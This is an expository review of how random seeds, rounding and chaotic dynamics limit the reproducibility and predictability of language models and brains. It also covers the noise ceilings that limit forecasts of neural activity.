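D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed early on how much the seed can matter in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data, just as the equation $x + y = 10$ has many solutions. These models may still differ on anything the data did not determine.

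To test this, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On standard test images, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the corrupted ones. Two copies also disagreed on about 16% of the standard images on average, so they made many different mistakes despite their similar scores.

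D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT, an early language model. They trained five versions from scratch, then fine-tuned each one 20 times by training it further on a specific task. When the models judged how similar two sentences are, the correlation between their scores and human ratings was always between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for professions and the real share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The researchers conclude that such a result describes one trained model and not the method used to train it.

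Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked these differences through training by measuring the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of models with different seeds. Early on, the models became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then grew apart as they began to use context, even though each was getting better at predicting text. Later, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did. At the end of training, the models agreed less about rare words than common ones, and less about nouns, verbs and adjectives than about words such as "the".

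These models were tiny by current standards, with between 14 million and 410 million parameters. *PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced most of the training runs that Fehlauer and colleagues analysed, found that training was broadly consistent across seeds, with a few outliers. Individual abilities can be less consistent. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models of the same size to add numbers and tested them on longer sums than they had seen. At many sizes, the models split into one group that did well and another that did poorly. An average score of 50% could then describe a population in which hardly any model scores close to 50%. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links sudden gains in such abilities to the moment when a model learns which earlier tokens it needs for the task.

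It is unclear how much of this variation remains in large models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds in models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the order of the training data stayed the same. But *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. The average probably looks steadier partly because differences on individual tasks cancel out. On a grammar test, the three models differed by 1.6 points.

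Fine-tuning a larger model can also give different results each time. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model repeatedly, and versions that differed only in their seeds disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions. This variation was enough to produce a misleading trend with the original seed, in which performance seemed to improve steadily as the number of training examples grew. Averaging over three new seeds made the trend disappear. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar on a benchmark. There is little comparable evidence for the largest commercial models, because training one several times to compare seeds would be extremely expensive.

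### Exact replay

If the weights, input, random seed and arithmetic stay the same, a language model will produce the same answer, and every activation will match to the last bit. A researcher can therefore change one word of the prompt or one activation inside the network, run the model again, and know that any difference comes from that change. A neuroscientist would have to average over many trials to separate the effect of an intervention from other variation.

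Making the arithmetic repeatable is the difficult part. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical answers only on the same type of hardware, with the same software and number format, and with the model divided among the chips in the same way. Training has similar requirements. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) repeated several training runs with the same nominal seed, and the final losses were very close but not identical. LMSYS and its collaborators forced every stage of a training process to use repeatable calculations, and two runs with an 8-billion-parameter model then followed identical curves.

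An outside user of a commercial model usually lacks most of what she would need to reproduce an answer exactly. She controls the text she sends, but the provider may add instructions to it. She doesn't have the weights, and she can't control the hardware, software or batch size. Anthropic tells developers that its results will not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0. RubyDoc.info's *Class* page on Anthropic's software library lists temperature among the settings for a request, but does not list a seed.

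OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a seed setting that makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic". OpenAI also returns a code, the system fingerprint, that lets users notice when the company has changed how it runs its models. But Microsoft, which also offers a seed setting, warns that answers may vary even when the seed and the fingerprint both match. OpenAI may be phasing out the setting. In a forum thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reports that OpenAI has marked it as deprecated in one interface and does not offer it in another.

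Such a user can still repeat the same input many times, as neuroscientists do. If 30 of 100 independent answers have some property, she can estimate its probability at 30%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The estimate may become invalid as soon as the provider changes the model, and she may not know when that happens.

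## Do small disturbances grow until prediction fails?

A tiny rounding difference can change the rest of a language model's answer, and a few ion channels can determine whether a neuron close to its threshold fires. The later effect depends on whether the system amplifies the difference or damps it. If the system keeps amplifying small differences, predictions can fail even when the forecaster knows its rules perfectly and its state almost perfectly.

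### Chaos and the prediction horizon

A simple rule with no randomness doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole number in front of the decimal point, and repeats with the result. Two sequences that start at 0.3001 and 0.3002 reach 0.6002 and 0.6004 after one step, and 0.2004 and 0.2008 after two. The gap doubles each time, so it grows from 0.0001 to about 0.1 after ten steps, and a few steps later the two sequences no longer resemble each other.

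This is an example of chaos, which is deterministic, bounded behaviour in which tiny differences between states grow exponentially on average. The definition includes "bounded" because differences can also grow exponentially in systems that are easy to predict. The gap between two savings accounts with the same interest rate and slightly different deposits grows exponentially, but anyone can calculate both balances to within a fraction of a per cent. The doubling rule, however, keeps values between 0 and 1 by dropping the whole number, so a small error ends up as large as the entire range of possible values.

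The Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda$, is the average exponential rate at which nearby states separate. If two states begin a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart, their distance after $t$ steps is roughly

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

For the doubling rule, $\lambda$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 per step. When the exponent is negative, the differences caused by small disturbances shrink toward zero.

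A forecast stays useful until its error reaches some tolerance $\Delta$. Setting $\delta(t) = \Delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the prediction horizon:

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Suppose errors grow exponentially at a rate $\lambda$ of 0.05 per step and the forecaster can tolerate an error of 0.1. With an initial error of $10^{-6}$, the forecast horizon is $20 \times \ln(100{,}000)$, or about 230 steps. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more accurately adds only $20 \times \ln(1000)$, or about 138 steps, and another thousandfold improvement adds another 138. More accurate measurement always extends the horizon, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the improvement.

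### Balanced networks in the brain

In many models, cortical neurons fire irregularly because their excitatory and inhibitory inputs nearly cancel. Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky (1996) showed in *Chaos in Neuronal Networks with Balanced Excitatory and Inhibitory Activity* that a network can reach this state without being tuned. If excitation exceeds inhibition, the inhibitory neurons also fire more and bring activity back down.

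As a rough calculation, suppose that a neuron receives an average of 400 excitatory and 400 inhibitory spikes over some short period, and each spike moves its voltage by one twentieth of the distance to the threshold. Either group alone would move the voltage by 20 times the distance to the threshold. Together they cancel on average, but if the spikes arrive independently, the difference between the two counts fluctuates by about $\sqrt{800}$, which moves the voltage by about 1.4 times the distance to the threshold. The neuron therefore fires at irregular times, when excitation happens to be far enough ahead.

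The same numbers may explain why such a network amplifies disturbances. One added spike moves each neuron it reaches a twentieth of the way to threshold, and perhaps one in twenty of those neurons is close enough to fire as a result. If the spike reaches 400 neurons, it causes about 20 more spikes, each of which disturbs other neurons. Inhibition can keep total activity the same, but the added spike soon changes which neurons fire and when.

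In *Sensitivity to Perturbations in Vivo Implies High Noise and Suggests Rate Coding in Cortex*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) looked for this amplification in living rats. They recorded from the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers and estimated that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it contacts. They also found that a single spike detectably raised the firing rate of the surrounding network. They concluded that precise spike times are too noisy to be reliable and that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates. The estimate of 28 covers only the first round of amplification, so the claim that the disturbance keeps growing rests partly on theory.

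Researchers can start a simulated network twice from the same state, which they cannot do with a brain. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) did this in *Cortical Reliability Amid Noise and Chaos*, using the Blue Brain Project's detailed model of about 31,000 neurons in a small piece of rat cortex. Random neurotransmitter release made the runs diverge rapidly. Yet a weak input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, could still trigger spikes whose timing matched across runs to within milliseconds.

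Noise that enters at every step also limits the prediction horizon. If the earlier system, with an exponent of 0.05, also received an independent random error of about $10^{-6}$ at every step, the forecast error would typically exceed the tolerance of 0.1 after about 208 steps, even with a perfect measurement of the initial state, because the early random errors would have grown by then. Better measurement can always extend the horizon in a purely deterministic system, but in a noisy one it stops helping once the measurement error is smaller than the noise.

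### Irregular activity without chaos

Irregular firing does not show whether a network is chaotic, because it can occur with either a positive or a negative Lyapunov exponent. In *Stable Irregular Dynamics in Complex Neural Networks*, Jahnke, Memmesheimer and Timme (2008) analysed networks in which every connection is inhibitory and signals arrive after a delay. The neurons fired as irregularly as those in a chaotic network, but small enough disturbances died away and the activity eventually settled into a repeating pattern. Most neurons in the cortex are excitatory, so the result does not establish that the cortex is stable.

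Input can also limit how much a chaotic network's responses vary. In *Structured chaos shapes spike-response noise entropy in balanced neural networks*, Lajoie, Thivierge and Shea-Brown (2014) simulated 500 neurons, 80% of them excitatory, and gave each neuron its own fluctuating input. They replayed the same inputs 2,000 times, changing only the network's starting state. Because the network was chaotic, its responses differed between runs, but some spikes recurred at almost the same moment every time.

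The entropy of one neuron's spikes given the input, a measure of the remaining variability, was 1.12 bits per unit of time (about an eighth of a second), compared with 3.67 bits for a Poisson process with the same firing rate. Replacing the signals from the neuron's neighbours with random spikes at the same average rates raised the entropy by 66%, so the neuron was less variable with chaotic neighbours than with random ones.

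The difference was much larger for the network as a whole. Its entropy was at least ten times lower than the sum of the individual neurons' entropies, because each neuron's spikes constrain what the others can do. An experimenter recording pairs of neurons could easily miss this, since the effect in pairs was only about 1%. But the network's entropy rose almost tenfold when Lajoie and colleagues made the steady part of the input stronger relative to its fluctuations, even though firing rates stayed the same. These results come from a simplified model in which every neuron receives its own direct signal, which drives it more strongly than sensory input drives most cortical neurons. Still, they fit the finding by Churchland and colleagues that variability falls when a stimulus arrives.

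Brette (2015) argues in *Philosophy of the Spike* that a chaotic system differs from a random one because similar states lead to similar behaviour for a while, so short-term forecasts work and short patterns can recur. He compares this to the weather, which nobody can forecast accurately more than about 15 days ahead, although a sharp drop in air pressure is still often followed by rain. He therefore rejects the argument that, because chaos makes exact spike times irreproducible, one may as well treat them as random draws at a given rate.

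The variables of a chaotic system also remain related to one another. In Edward Lorenz's model of moving air, three numbers change chaotically but together trace out a thin, folded surface. Drawing each number independently from its long-run distribution would produce combinations that never occur in the model. Similarly, generating each neuron's spikes at random from its firing rate alone would discard relations between neurons that may matter.

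Brette is right that chaos alone does not justify replacing spikes with rates. How much the relations between spikes matter in a living brain is a separate question, and synaptic noise blurs those relations to some extent. His argument also does not change the prediction horizon, since it concerns what an observer can predict within it.

### The ambiguity of whole-brain recordings

Measuring a Lyapunov exponent requires two nearly identical states. Researchers cannot return a brain to an earlier state, so they search a long recording for two moments that look alike and measure how quickly the signal diverges afterwards. But a scalp electrode picks up the combined activity of a huge number of cells, so two moments can look identical in the recording while the brain is in very different states. The later divergence then reflects a large initial difference that the recording missed.

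Noise can also produce a positive exponent in a stable system. If the system receives random shocks, two nearly identical states will soon differ by about the size of the shocks, which looks like rapid growth on a short enough timescale. The frequencies in a signal can't distinguish noise from chaos either, because both spread its power over a broad band (Farid, 2026, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*).

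Early studies reported chaos with only a few dimensions in the electroencephalogram (EEG), the recording of electrical activity from the scalp. Theiler and Rapp (1996) checked such evidence with better controls in *Re-examination of the Evidence for Low-Dimensional, Nonlinear Structure in the Human Electroencephalogram* and no longer found this kind of chaos, although some recordings contained structure that a simple linear model with noise could not explain. These results do not rule out chaos with many dimensions, which a large balanced network would produce and which is the hardest kind to identify from a scalp recording.

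### Disturbing a language model

An experimenter can restart a language model repeatedly. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) used this advantage to test a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They slightly altered the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens when they enter the network. They then generated text with greedy decoding, so that random sampling could not cause a difference.

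In about 90% of the pairs of runs, both runs chose the same tokens at first, and the difference between their activations sometimes shrank. Then two leading tokens came close enough in probability for the disturbance to reverse their order. From that token on, the runs were continuing different texts, and the distance between their activations jumped. The distances did not show the smooth exponential growth in the definition of chaos, and exponential curves fitted them poorly. Jaca and colleagues state that the Lyapunov exponent cannot be estimated robustly because tokens are discrete. They suggest counting the tokens before the first difference instead.

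They also followed disturbances through the layers of a single run. The model is a transformer, the design behind most current LLMs, and each layer contains several parts with different effects:

| Part of a layer | What it does | Effect on a small difference |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Combines information from earlier tokens | Can stretch it and passes it on to later tokens |
| Feed-forward block | Processes each token's activations separately | Usually stretches it |
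| Normalisation | Rescales the activations to a standard size | Damps it |
| Residual connection | Adds a block's input to its output | Carries it forward |

Normalisation damps differences by removing any change that only makes the activations larger or smaller overall, and by shrinking every difference when it scales down activations that earlier blocks have inflated. The role of residual connections is less clear. According to the paper's abstract they promote stability, but according to its detailed analysis they are the path through which a disturbance persists. With all parts combined, a disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network and shrank towards the end.

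To test the role of attention, Jaca and colleagues limited how many previous tokens the model could attend to. When each token could attend only to itself, the disturbance could not spread. With very short windows, the runs diverged almost immediately because the last few tokens of the altered prompt dominated the choice of the next token. With intermediate windows, the runs never diverged, because both produced enough identical tokens to fill the window before the altered prompt could change the output. With long windows, the prompt stayed within the window and the runs diverged after a delay. A disturbance can therefore disappear completely from a language model if the place where it entered leaves the attention window before any token changes.

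A network may not stretch differences even if its individual parts do. For example, one layer might stretch distances tenfold from north to south, and the next might stretch them tenfold from east to west. Multiplying the two figures gives a hundredfold stretch, but no distance grows more than tenfold.

Farid found a similar mismatch in two small models from the Pythia family, using published copies saved at many points during training. For each layer, Farid calculated the factor by which it stretches a difference in its most sensitive direction, beyond any growth in the activations themselves. In the model with 70 million parameters, this factor rose during training from about 2 to about 10 on average. But when Farid measured the six layers together, the stretching per layer (without subtracting the growth of the activations) rose only from a factor of about 2.4 to about 3. Before training,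 the whole network produced 67% of the stretching, on a logarithmic scale, that its layers could have produced if perfectly aligned. After training, the share was 36%. In the model with 160 million parameters, it fell from 52% to 22%.

Training thus made each layer more sensitive, but the layers' directions of greatest sensitivity lined up less well. The measurements used eight prompts of 16 tokens each and covered only a single pass through the network. Farid leaves open whether larger models behave the same way, and says no one has yet measured a Lyapunov exponent for generating text token by token.

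### Feeding back an average instead of a token

Some newer inference methods avoid choosing a token at every step. They feed the model a weighted average of all the token embeddings $e_v$, using the model's own probabilities as weights:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \sum_v P(v \mid x)\, e_v$$

If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.7 and "was" 0.3, the next input is a blend of the two words. The blend can change by any small amount, so a tiny difference can affect the next input even if the tokens' ranking stays the same. Jones (2026) studied this loop in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*. To make the loop a fixed rule like the doubling rule, he kept the prompt constant and replaced a single input vector at every step.

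Jones measured the Lyapunov exponent by running a second copy of the loop from a state $10^{-6}$ away and resetting the distance to that value after each step. The loop either settled into repetition, such as "is it is it", or wandered without a pattern, depending on the temperature and on a fixed vector he added to the activations. Even without the added vector, eleven of the fourteen models in one set of tests were chaotic at some temperatures.

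For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, the change in the next state per unit of change in the current one is

$$DF = \frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\, J$$

where $J$ is the response of the network to its input, $T$ is the temperature, and $\Sigma_p$ measures how far apart the embeddings of the competing tokens lie. With only two candidates, $\Sigma_p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 if both have a probability of one half but only about 0.01 if one has 99%. At a high temperature, dividing by $T$ makes the change small. At a low temperature, one token usually takes nearly all the probability and $\Sigma_p$ all but vanishes. Chaos therefore appears mostly in between. In four long tests without the added vector, Jones found it at temperatures from about 0.6 to 1.9.

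He also ran loops twice, changing only how the computer grouped the calculations, so that the runs differed by rounding alone. With high-precision 64-bit numbers, the two runs drifted apart by more than 1% in 190 of 192 chaotic loops, but stayed within 1% in 182 of 192 repeating loops. Their most probable tokens eventually differed in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the repeating ones. The chaotic runs separated at about the time their Lyapunov exponents implied. For example, at an exponent of 0.30 per step, a relative error of $10^{-15}$ should reach 1% after about 100 steps.

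This is a successful test of the horizon formula inside a real language model, though not under normal operating conditions. In a 16-bit format, the two runs diverged within a step or two almost everywhere, even in repeating loops. Jones also stresses that ordinary generation, which samples tokens and adds them to a growing text, is a different system.

### Is "chaos" the right word for generated text?

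Ordinary text generation is sensitive to small disturbances, but not in the way a chaotic system is. Under greedy decoding, a disturbance changes the text only if it is larger than the gap between the two leading scores. Suppose it shifts that gap by a small amount $\epsilon$ at every token, and that small gaps of all sizes are about equally common. The chance that the text changes at a given token is then proportional to $\epsilon$, so the expected number of tokens before the first change is proportional to $1/\epsilon$. Making the disturbance a thousand times smaller therefore makes the wait a thousand times longer, whereas in a chaotic system it would only add a fixed number of steps.

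Yuan and colleagues' comparison of number formats provides a rough test of whether rounding errors grow exponentially. Four or five extra digits of precision kept nearly all of one reasoning model's answers from diverging. If the errors grew exponentially at 0.05 per token, the extra digits would have delayed divergence by only around 200 tokens. Reasoning models' answers are usually much longer than that, so most would probably still have diverged. The result fits much better with divergence caused by rare near-ties between candidate tokens. Extra precision therefore prevents divergence in language models more effectively than the horizon formula would suggest.

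A language model with a fixed context window and greedy decoding can be in only finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat itself, which a truly chaotic system never does. The same is true of any weather simulation on a digital computer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are $50{,}000^{1000}$ possible texts, so the repetition may take far longer to appear than any run that anyone could complete.

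A more serious problem is that real runs are short. A Lyapunov exponent is a long-run average, but a forward pass has between 6 and about 100 layers, each with its own weights, and an answer ends after some number of tokens. The model also never returns to an earlier state, because the text keeps growing. Short runs can mislead even in Jones's loops, where none of these difficulties arises. He continued 192 apparently chaotic loops from one of his scans for 100,000 steps, and 49 settled into a repetition, some only after tens of thousands of steps.

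Greedy decoding can also make text less sensitive to small disturbances as it goes on. Farid let GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continue 40 prompts, and 37 of the texts ended in a loop that repeated the same few words or sentences. Each repetition made the next one more certain, and the smallest gap between the highest and second-highest scores in a cycle rose from a median of 0.36 in the second cycle to 3.63 in the twentieth. By then, a rounding error that could have changed the text early on would have had no effect. An observer who recognises such a loop can predict the text almost perfectly, at least until a random draw at a higher temperature breaks it.

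"Sensitive to small disturbances" is therefore a safer description of ordinary generation than "chaotic". The point where two texts diverge is also a poor measure of how much their content differs. The repeated answers about Richard Feynman, for example, first diverged in how they worded his birthplace.

### Does chaos limit the prediction of people?

In *Chaos and Intrinsic Unpredictability* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits prediction even for a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. A superintelligence could build a better model of a brain, but it couldn't eliminate the error in its initial measurements, and how far ahead it could predict would grow only with the logarithm of their precision. If a person's brain is chaotic, no observer could predict everything that person will do far in advance.

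If its premise holds, the argument is sound for exact behaviour, because nobody could predict every spike in a noisy, chaotic network for long. But nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for human decisions, and a large exponent for spikes need not imply a large one for decisions. Brette describes two neurons that can each supply the same part of a signal, so that exactly one of them must fire. A tiny disturbance may decide which one does. Recordings from either cell would look unreliable, but the signal that reaches the rest of the brain would be the same every time.

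Chaos also leaves many statistics predictable. Under the doubling rule, almost every starting number produces a sequence that spends 10% of its time between 0.3 and 0.4, even though someone with a slightly wrong starting value can't predict when. How often a person will accept a certain kind of offer is also a frequency, so predicting it doesn't require a complete history of the person's neurons. Such frequencies can change because people learn and their circumstances shift, but that is a different obstacle from chaos.

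Prediction is limited even less if the observer can measure the state again. With an exponent of 0.05, an error of $10^{-4}$ grows by a factor of about 148 in 100 steps, to 0.015. If she measures the state every 100 steps, her error never comes near the tolerance of 0.1. Jones showed that such corrections help in a small language model that feeds back averaged embeddings. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations changed the model's answers to 47% of 128 addition problems. When he also reset the model's stored activations and scores to those of a reference run before every step, only 0.8% of the answers changed.

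Feedback can help an observer steer a system as well as predict it. A salesperson doesn't need to foresee a whole conversation if she can respond to each objection as it comes up. In a chaotic system, a small, well-timed push can have a large effect. Heninger and Johnson's limit applies most strongly to an observer who has to forecast one particular decision long in advance, without further observations.

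## How accurately can activity in a brain be predicted?

Noise and sensitivity to small disturbances rule out a perfect forecast of a brain's activity, but imperfect forecasts can be informative. Some models predict a brain's response to a stimulus, such as a film, while others predict later activity from earlier activity. Their published scores range from below 0.1 to above 0.7, largely because researchers score different things. Interpreting a score requires knowing the highest score a model could achieve.

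### The noise ceiling

Suppose an experimenter shows an animal many pictures, each of them several times. She can split a neuron's response on each trial into a repeatable part, which is the average response that the picture would evoke over endlessly many trials, and a remainder that differs from trial to trial. Let $S$ be the variance of the repeatable part across pictures and $N$ the variance of the remainder. The two are uncorrelated, so single responses have a variance of $S + N$. A model that receives only the picture can at best predict the repeatable part exactly, which leaves errors with a variance of $N$. The highest explained variance it can reach is therefore

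$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{N}{S+N} = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

This is the noise ceiling for single trials. Averaging the responses over $n$ trials leaves $S$ unchanged but divides the variance of the remainder by $n$, provided that the trials are independent:

$$R^2_{\max}(n) = \frac{S}{S+N/n}$$

If $S$ is 1 and $N$ is 3, the ceiling is 25% for one trial and $1/1.3$, or about 77%, for the average of ten trials. The average is easier to predict because averaging reduces the noise, but the neuron itself is no more predictable.

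Nobody can run endlessly many trials, but she can estimate $S$ from a few. The averaged responses have a variance of $S + N/n$ and the single responses have a variance of $S + N$, so she has two equations for two unknowns:

$$S = \frac{n\,\text{Var}(\text{averages}) - \text{Var}(\text{single responses})}{n-1}$$

In the example with ten trials, the variances are 1.3 and 4, and the formula gives $(13 - 4)/9 = 1$, as it should.

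Many neuroscientists report the correlation between predicted and measured responses, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none. Explained variance is the square of the correlation when the prediction is correctly scaled, so the ceilings in the example, expressed as correlations, are 0.5 for one trial and 0.88 for ten. Researchers often divide the measured correlation by its ceiling, so a normalised score of 1 means the model predicts the repeatable part of the response perfectly.

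A model can have a high normalised score and still predict single trials poorly. Suppose a model scores 0.7 after normalisation for the neuron in the example. Its correlation with single responses is $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$, so it explains about 12% of their variance.

The ceiling also depends on the model's inputs. A model given data on the animal's movements or the activity of other neurons, in addition to the stimulus, can exceed a ceiling calculated for the stimulus alone.

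### Responses in the visual cortex of mice

Wang, Fahey and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict how the mouse visual cortex responds to video (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, 2025). They measured activity with calcium imaging, in which a protein inside each neuron glows more brightly when the cell is active. Their microscope took between six and seven readings a second, which is too slow to time individual spikes.

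The network has four parts. One uses the mouse's eye position to calculate which part of the video reaches its retina, and another processes its running speed and pupil size. A large shared core then extracts visual features, and the fourth part combines these features into a prediction for each neuron. Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then kept it fixed and fitted only the other three parts to new mice.

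A model already trained on other mice needed less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse to bring the median neuron's normalised correlation above 0.65. A score of 0.65 means that the model explains about 42% of the repeatable variance. Models trained on a single mouse alone needed more than an hour of data to reach that level.

The model was trained only on natural video, but it also predicted responses to still images, moving dots, patterned noise and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, the median score passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse. For neurons that strongly preferred lines at a certain angle, the model's estimate of that angle typically differed from the measured one by 4 degrees. These are good results for unfamiliar stimuli, although the mice were still watching a screen with their heads held in place.

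Removing running speed and pupil size from the model lowered its accuracy by only 2.8%. This probably understates how much behaviour affects neural activity, because the scores compare responses averaged over repetitions of the same video, and averaging probably cancels much of the variation that behaviour causes.

Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMouse*, scored single trials instead and did not correct for the noise ceiling. They trained models on recordings from 2.3 million neurons in the visual cortex of 73 mice. Each model had to predict one second of activity from various combinations of inputs. A version with 80 million parameters achieved the following correlations:

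| Information the model receives | Correlation on single trials |
|---|---|
| The previous second of activity | 0.25 |
| The previous second of activity and the video | 0.34 |
| Activity of 256 other neurons, including during the predicted second | 0.29 |
| Activity of 256 other neurons and the video | 0.37 |

The best of these scores corresponds to about 14% of the variance. It is not comparable with the much higher 0.65 of Wang and colleagues, because it includes all the variation between trials, while theirs excludes most of it. The table also shows that other neurons carry information that the video does not, as expected if some of the variability reflects a shared internal state.

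Increasing the number of parameters beyond 80 million brought little improvement, whereas adding recordings kept helping. Willeke and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data currently limits such models. Even without an estimate of how much variance is predictable, the continued gains from data suggest that the larger models had not captured all of it.

### Human brain scans

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so most predictions of human brain activity are predictions of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) signals. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag neural activity by several seconds and combine the effects of very many cells.

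*The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025) invited teams to predict the fMRI responses of people watching films. The organisers supplied 65 hours of training data from four participants, recorded mostly during episodes of the sitcom *Friends*, and tested the entries on films absent from that data. Each entry's score was the correlation between predicted and measured activity over time, averaged over participants and 1,000 regions of the cortex (Eren, Kucukahmetler and Scherf, *Multimodal Recurrent Ensembles for Predicting Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies*, 2025).

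The winning team in Algonauts 2025, from Meta, scored a correlation of 0.215, which corresponds to less than 5% of the variance. Some regions were far easier to predict, and the third-placed team reached 0.63 in its best one. Scotti and Tripathy (2025), in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*, note that the leading teams had very similar scores despite using different designs. All of them fed the films into existing AI models for images, sound and language, then trained a mapping from the resulting activations to brain activity. Scotti and Tripathy's own team came fourth with 0.209, using an entirely linear mapping. The ranking depended mostly on how well each team averaged the predictions of many models.

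Such close scores might mean that the teams were near the noise ceiling, or that they had the same limitations because they used similar inputs and the same training data. It's impossible to tell which from the uncorrected scores. The models could also use the whole film, so they weren't forecasting in the ordinary sense. The second-placed team improved its results slightly by letting its model use upcoming scenes to predict the current response.

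d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, present a successor to the winning model, TRIBE v2. They trained it on 25 people and tested it on 695 others, with more than 1,000 hours of recordings altogether. In four separate datasets, its predictions matched the average response of a group better than the scans of most individual members did. In the dataset with the clearest signal, the model's correlation with the group average was close to 0.4, about twice that of the median individual.

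The noise ceiling suggests that the model can achieve this result without capturing a person's brain activity better than a scan does. An individual's scan contains noise and personal quirks, most of which disappear from the group average. The model's prediction contains neither, so it can resemble the average more closely than a real scan does. If a typical person's scan has a correlation of 0.2 with the group average and the model's prediction has one of 0.4, the prediction's correlation with that person's scan is roughly 0.08 (0.2 × 0.4), assuming that individual deviations are unrelated to the prediction. Further training on at most an hour of a person's own scans significantly improved the predictions for that person.

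d'Ascoli and colleagues also used TRIBE v2 to repeat classic experiments without any participants. When they gave it flashed pictures, it predicted activity in the regions known to respond to faces, places, bodies and written words. Researchers could use such a model to choose between experiments before booking a scanner. However, a model that reproduces well-known averages might still fail to predict a surprising result, or how one participant will differ from another.

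It is unclear how much predictions would improve with more data. Scotti and Tripathy thought the original TRIBE's gains from more data were levelling off, whereas d'Ascoli and colleagues report that TRIBE v2 improves in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, without a plateau. These descriptions are less contradictory than they sound, because under a logarithmic trend, going from 40 to 80 hours per person adds only as much as going from 10 to 20. Plotted against hours, the curve flattens but keeps rising.

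### Forecasting the next fraction of a second

*SpikeProphecy* (Minnick, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well neural networks can forecast spikes in mice from past spikes alone. The networks received half a second of activity from hundreds of neurons and predicted how many spikes each neuron would fire in the next 50 milliseconds. In 39 recording sessions with about 27,000 neurons, the best network's forecast of the total number of spikes had a correlation of 0.76 with the actual total. For single neurons, the same forecasts had an average correlation between 0.08 and 0.18, depending on the brain region. Weighting the average toward neurons whose activity varied more raised it to 0.50.

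The noise ceiling explains why the summed activity of many neurons can be so much easier to predict than the activity of each one. Suppose a neuron fires 0.25 spikes per window on average, and its expected count varies over time with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the spikes otherwise follow a Poisson process, then $S = 0.1^2 = 0.01$ and $N = 0.25$. Even someone who knew the expected count at every moment could explain less than 4% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. If the expected counts of 700 such neurons rise and fall together, the standard deviation of their expected total is 70, so $S = 4{,}900$, whereas $N$ is only $700 \times 0.25 = 175$. The ceiling rises to 97%. In practice, neurons share only some of their fluctuations, so the contrast is smaller.

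Neurons that fired regularly were the hardest to forecast. Those with a Fano factor below 1 had an average correlation of 0.07, compared with 0.15 for the others. Minnick and colleagues suggest that processes inside these cells set their rhythm, so the recent activity of the population is little help in predicting it. Small timing errors also lower the correlation sharply when a neuron's count hardly varies.

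A low average error doesn't always mean a good forecast either. Repeating each neuron's last spike count produced a correlation of about zero, yet its average error was 0.260 spikes, lower than the best network's 0.283. The error was low because most windows contain no spikes, so a forecast of zero is usually right. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an average error below 0.02 in predicted spike probabilities, which is hard to judge for the same reason. If most of those probabilities are close to zero, a model could achieve a small error by always predicting values near zero.

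### How the state of the cortex affects forecasts

The state of the brain can affect how far ahead its activity can be predicted. Fakhraei, Gautam and Shew (2017) recorded slow voltage fluctuations at 32 points in the cortex of anaesthetised rats (*State-dependent intrinsic predictability of cortical network dynamics*). In some recordings they used drugs to strengthen or weaken inhibition. Stronger inhibition mostly made neurons fire independently of one another, while weaker inhibition made them fire in large synchronous bursts.

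They fitted a linear model to a stretch of activity lasting 0.8 to 2 seconds, then used it to forecast what came next. Their score divides the size of the actual signal by the size of the forecast error, so predicting a flat line at zero would score 1. Forecasts of the next 10 to 100 milliseconds were better in synchronous states. Over 1 to 2 seconds the trend reversed, although all of those forecasts were poor.

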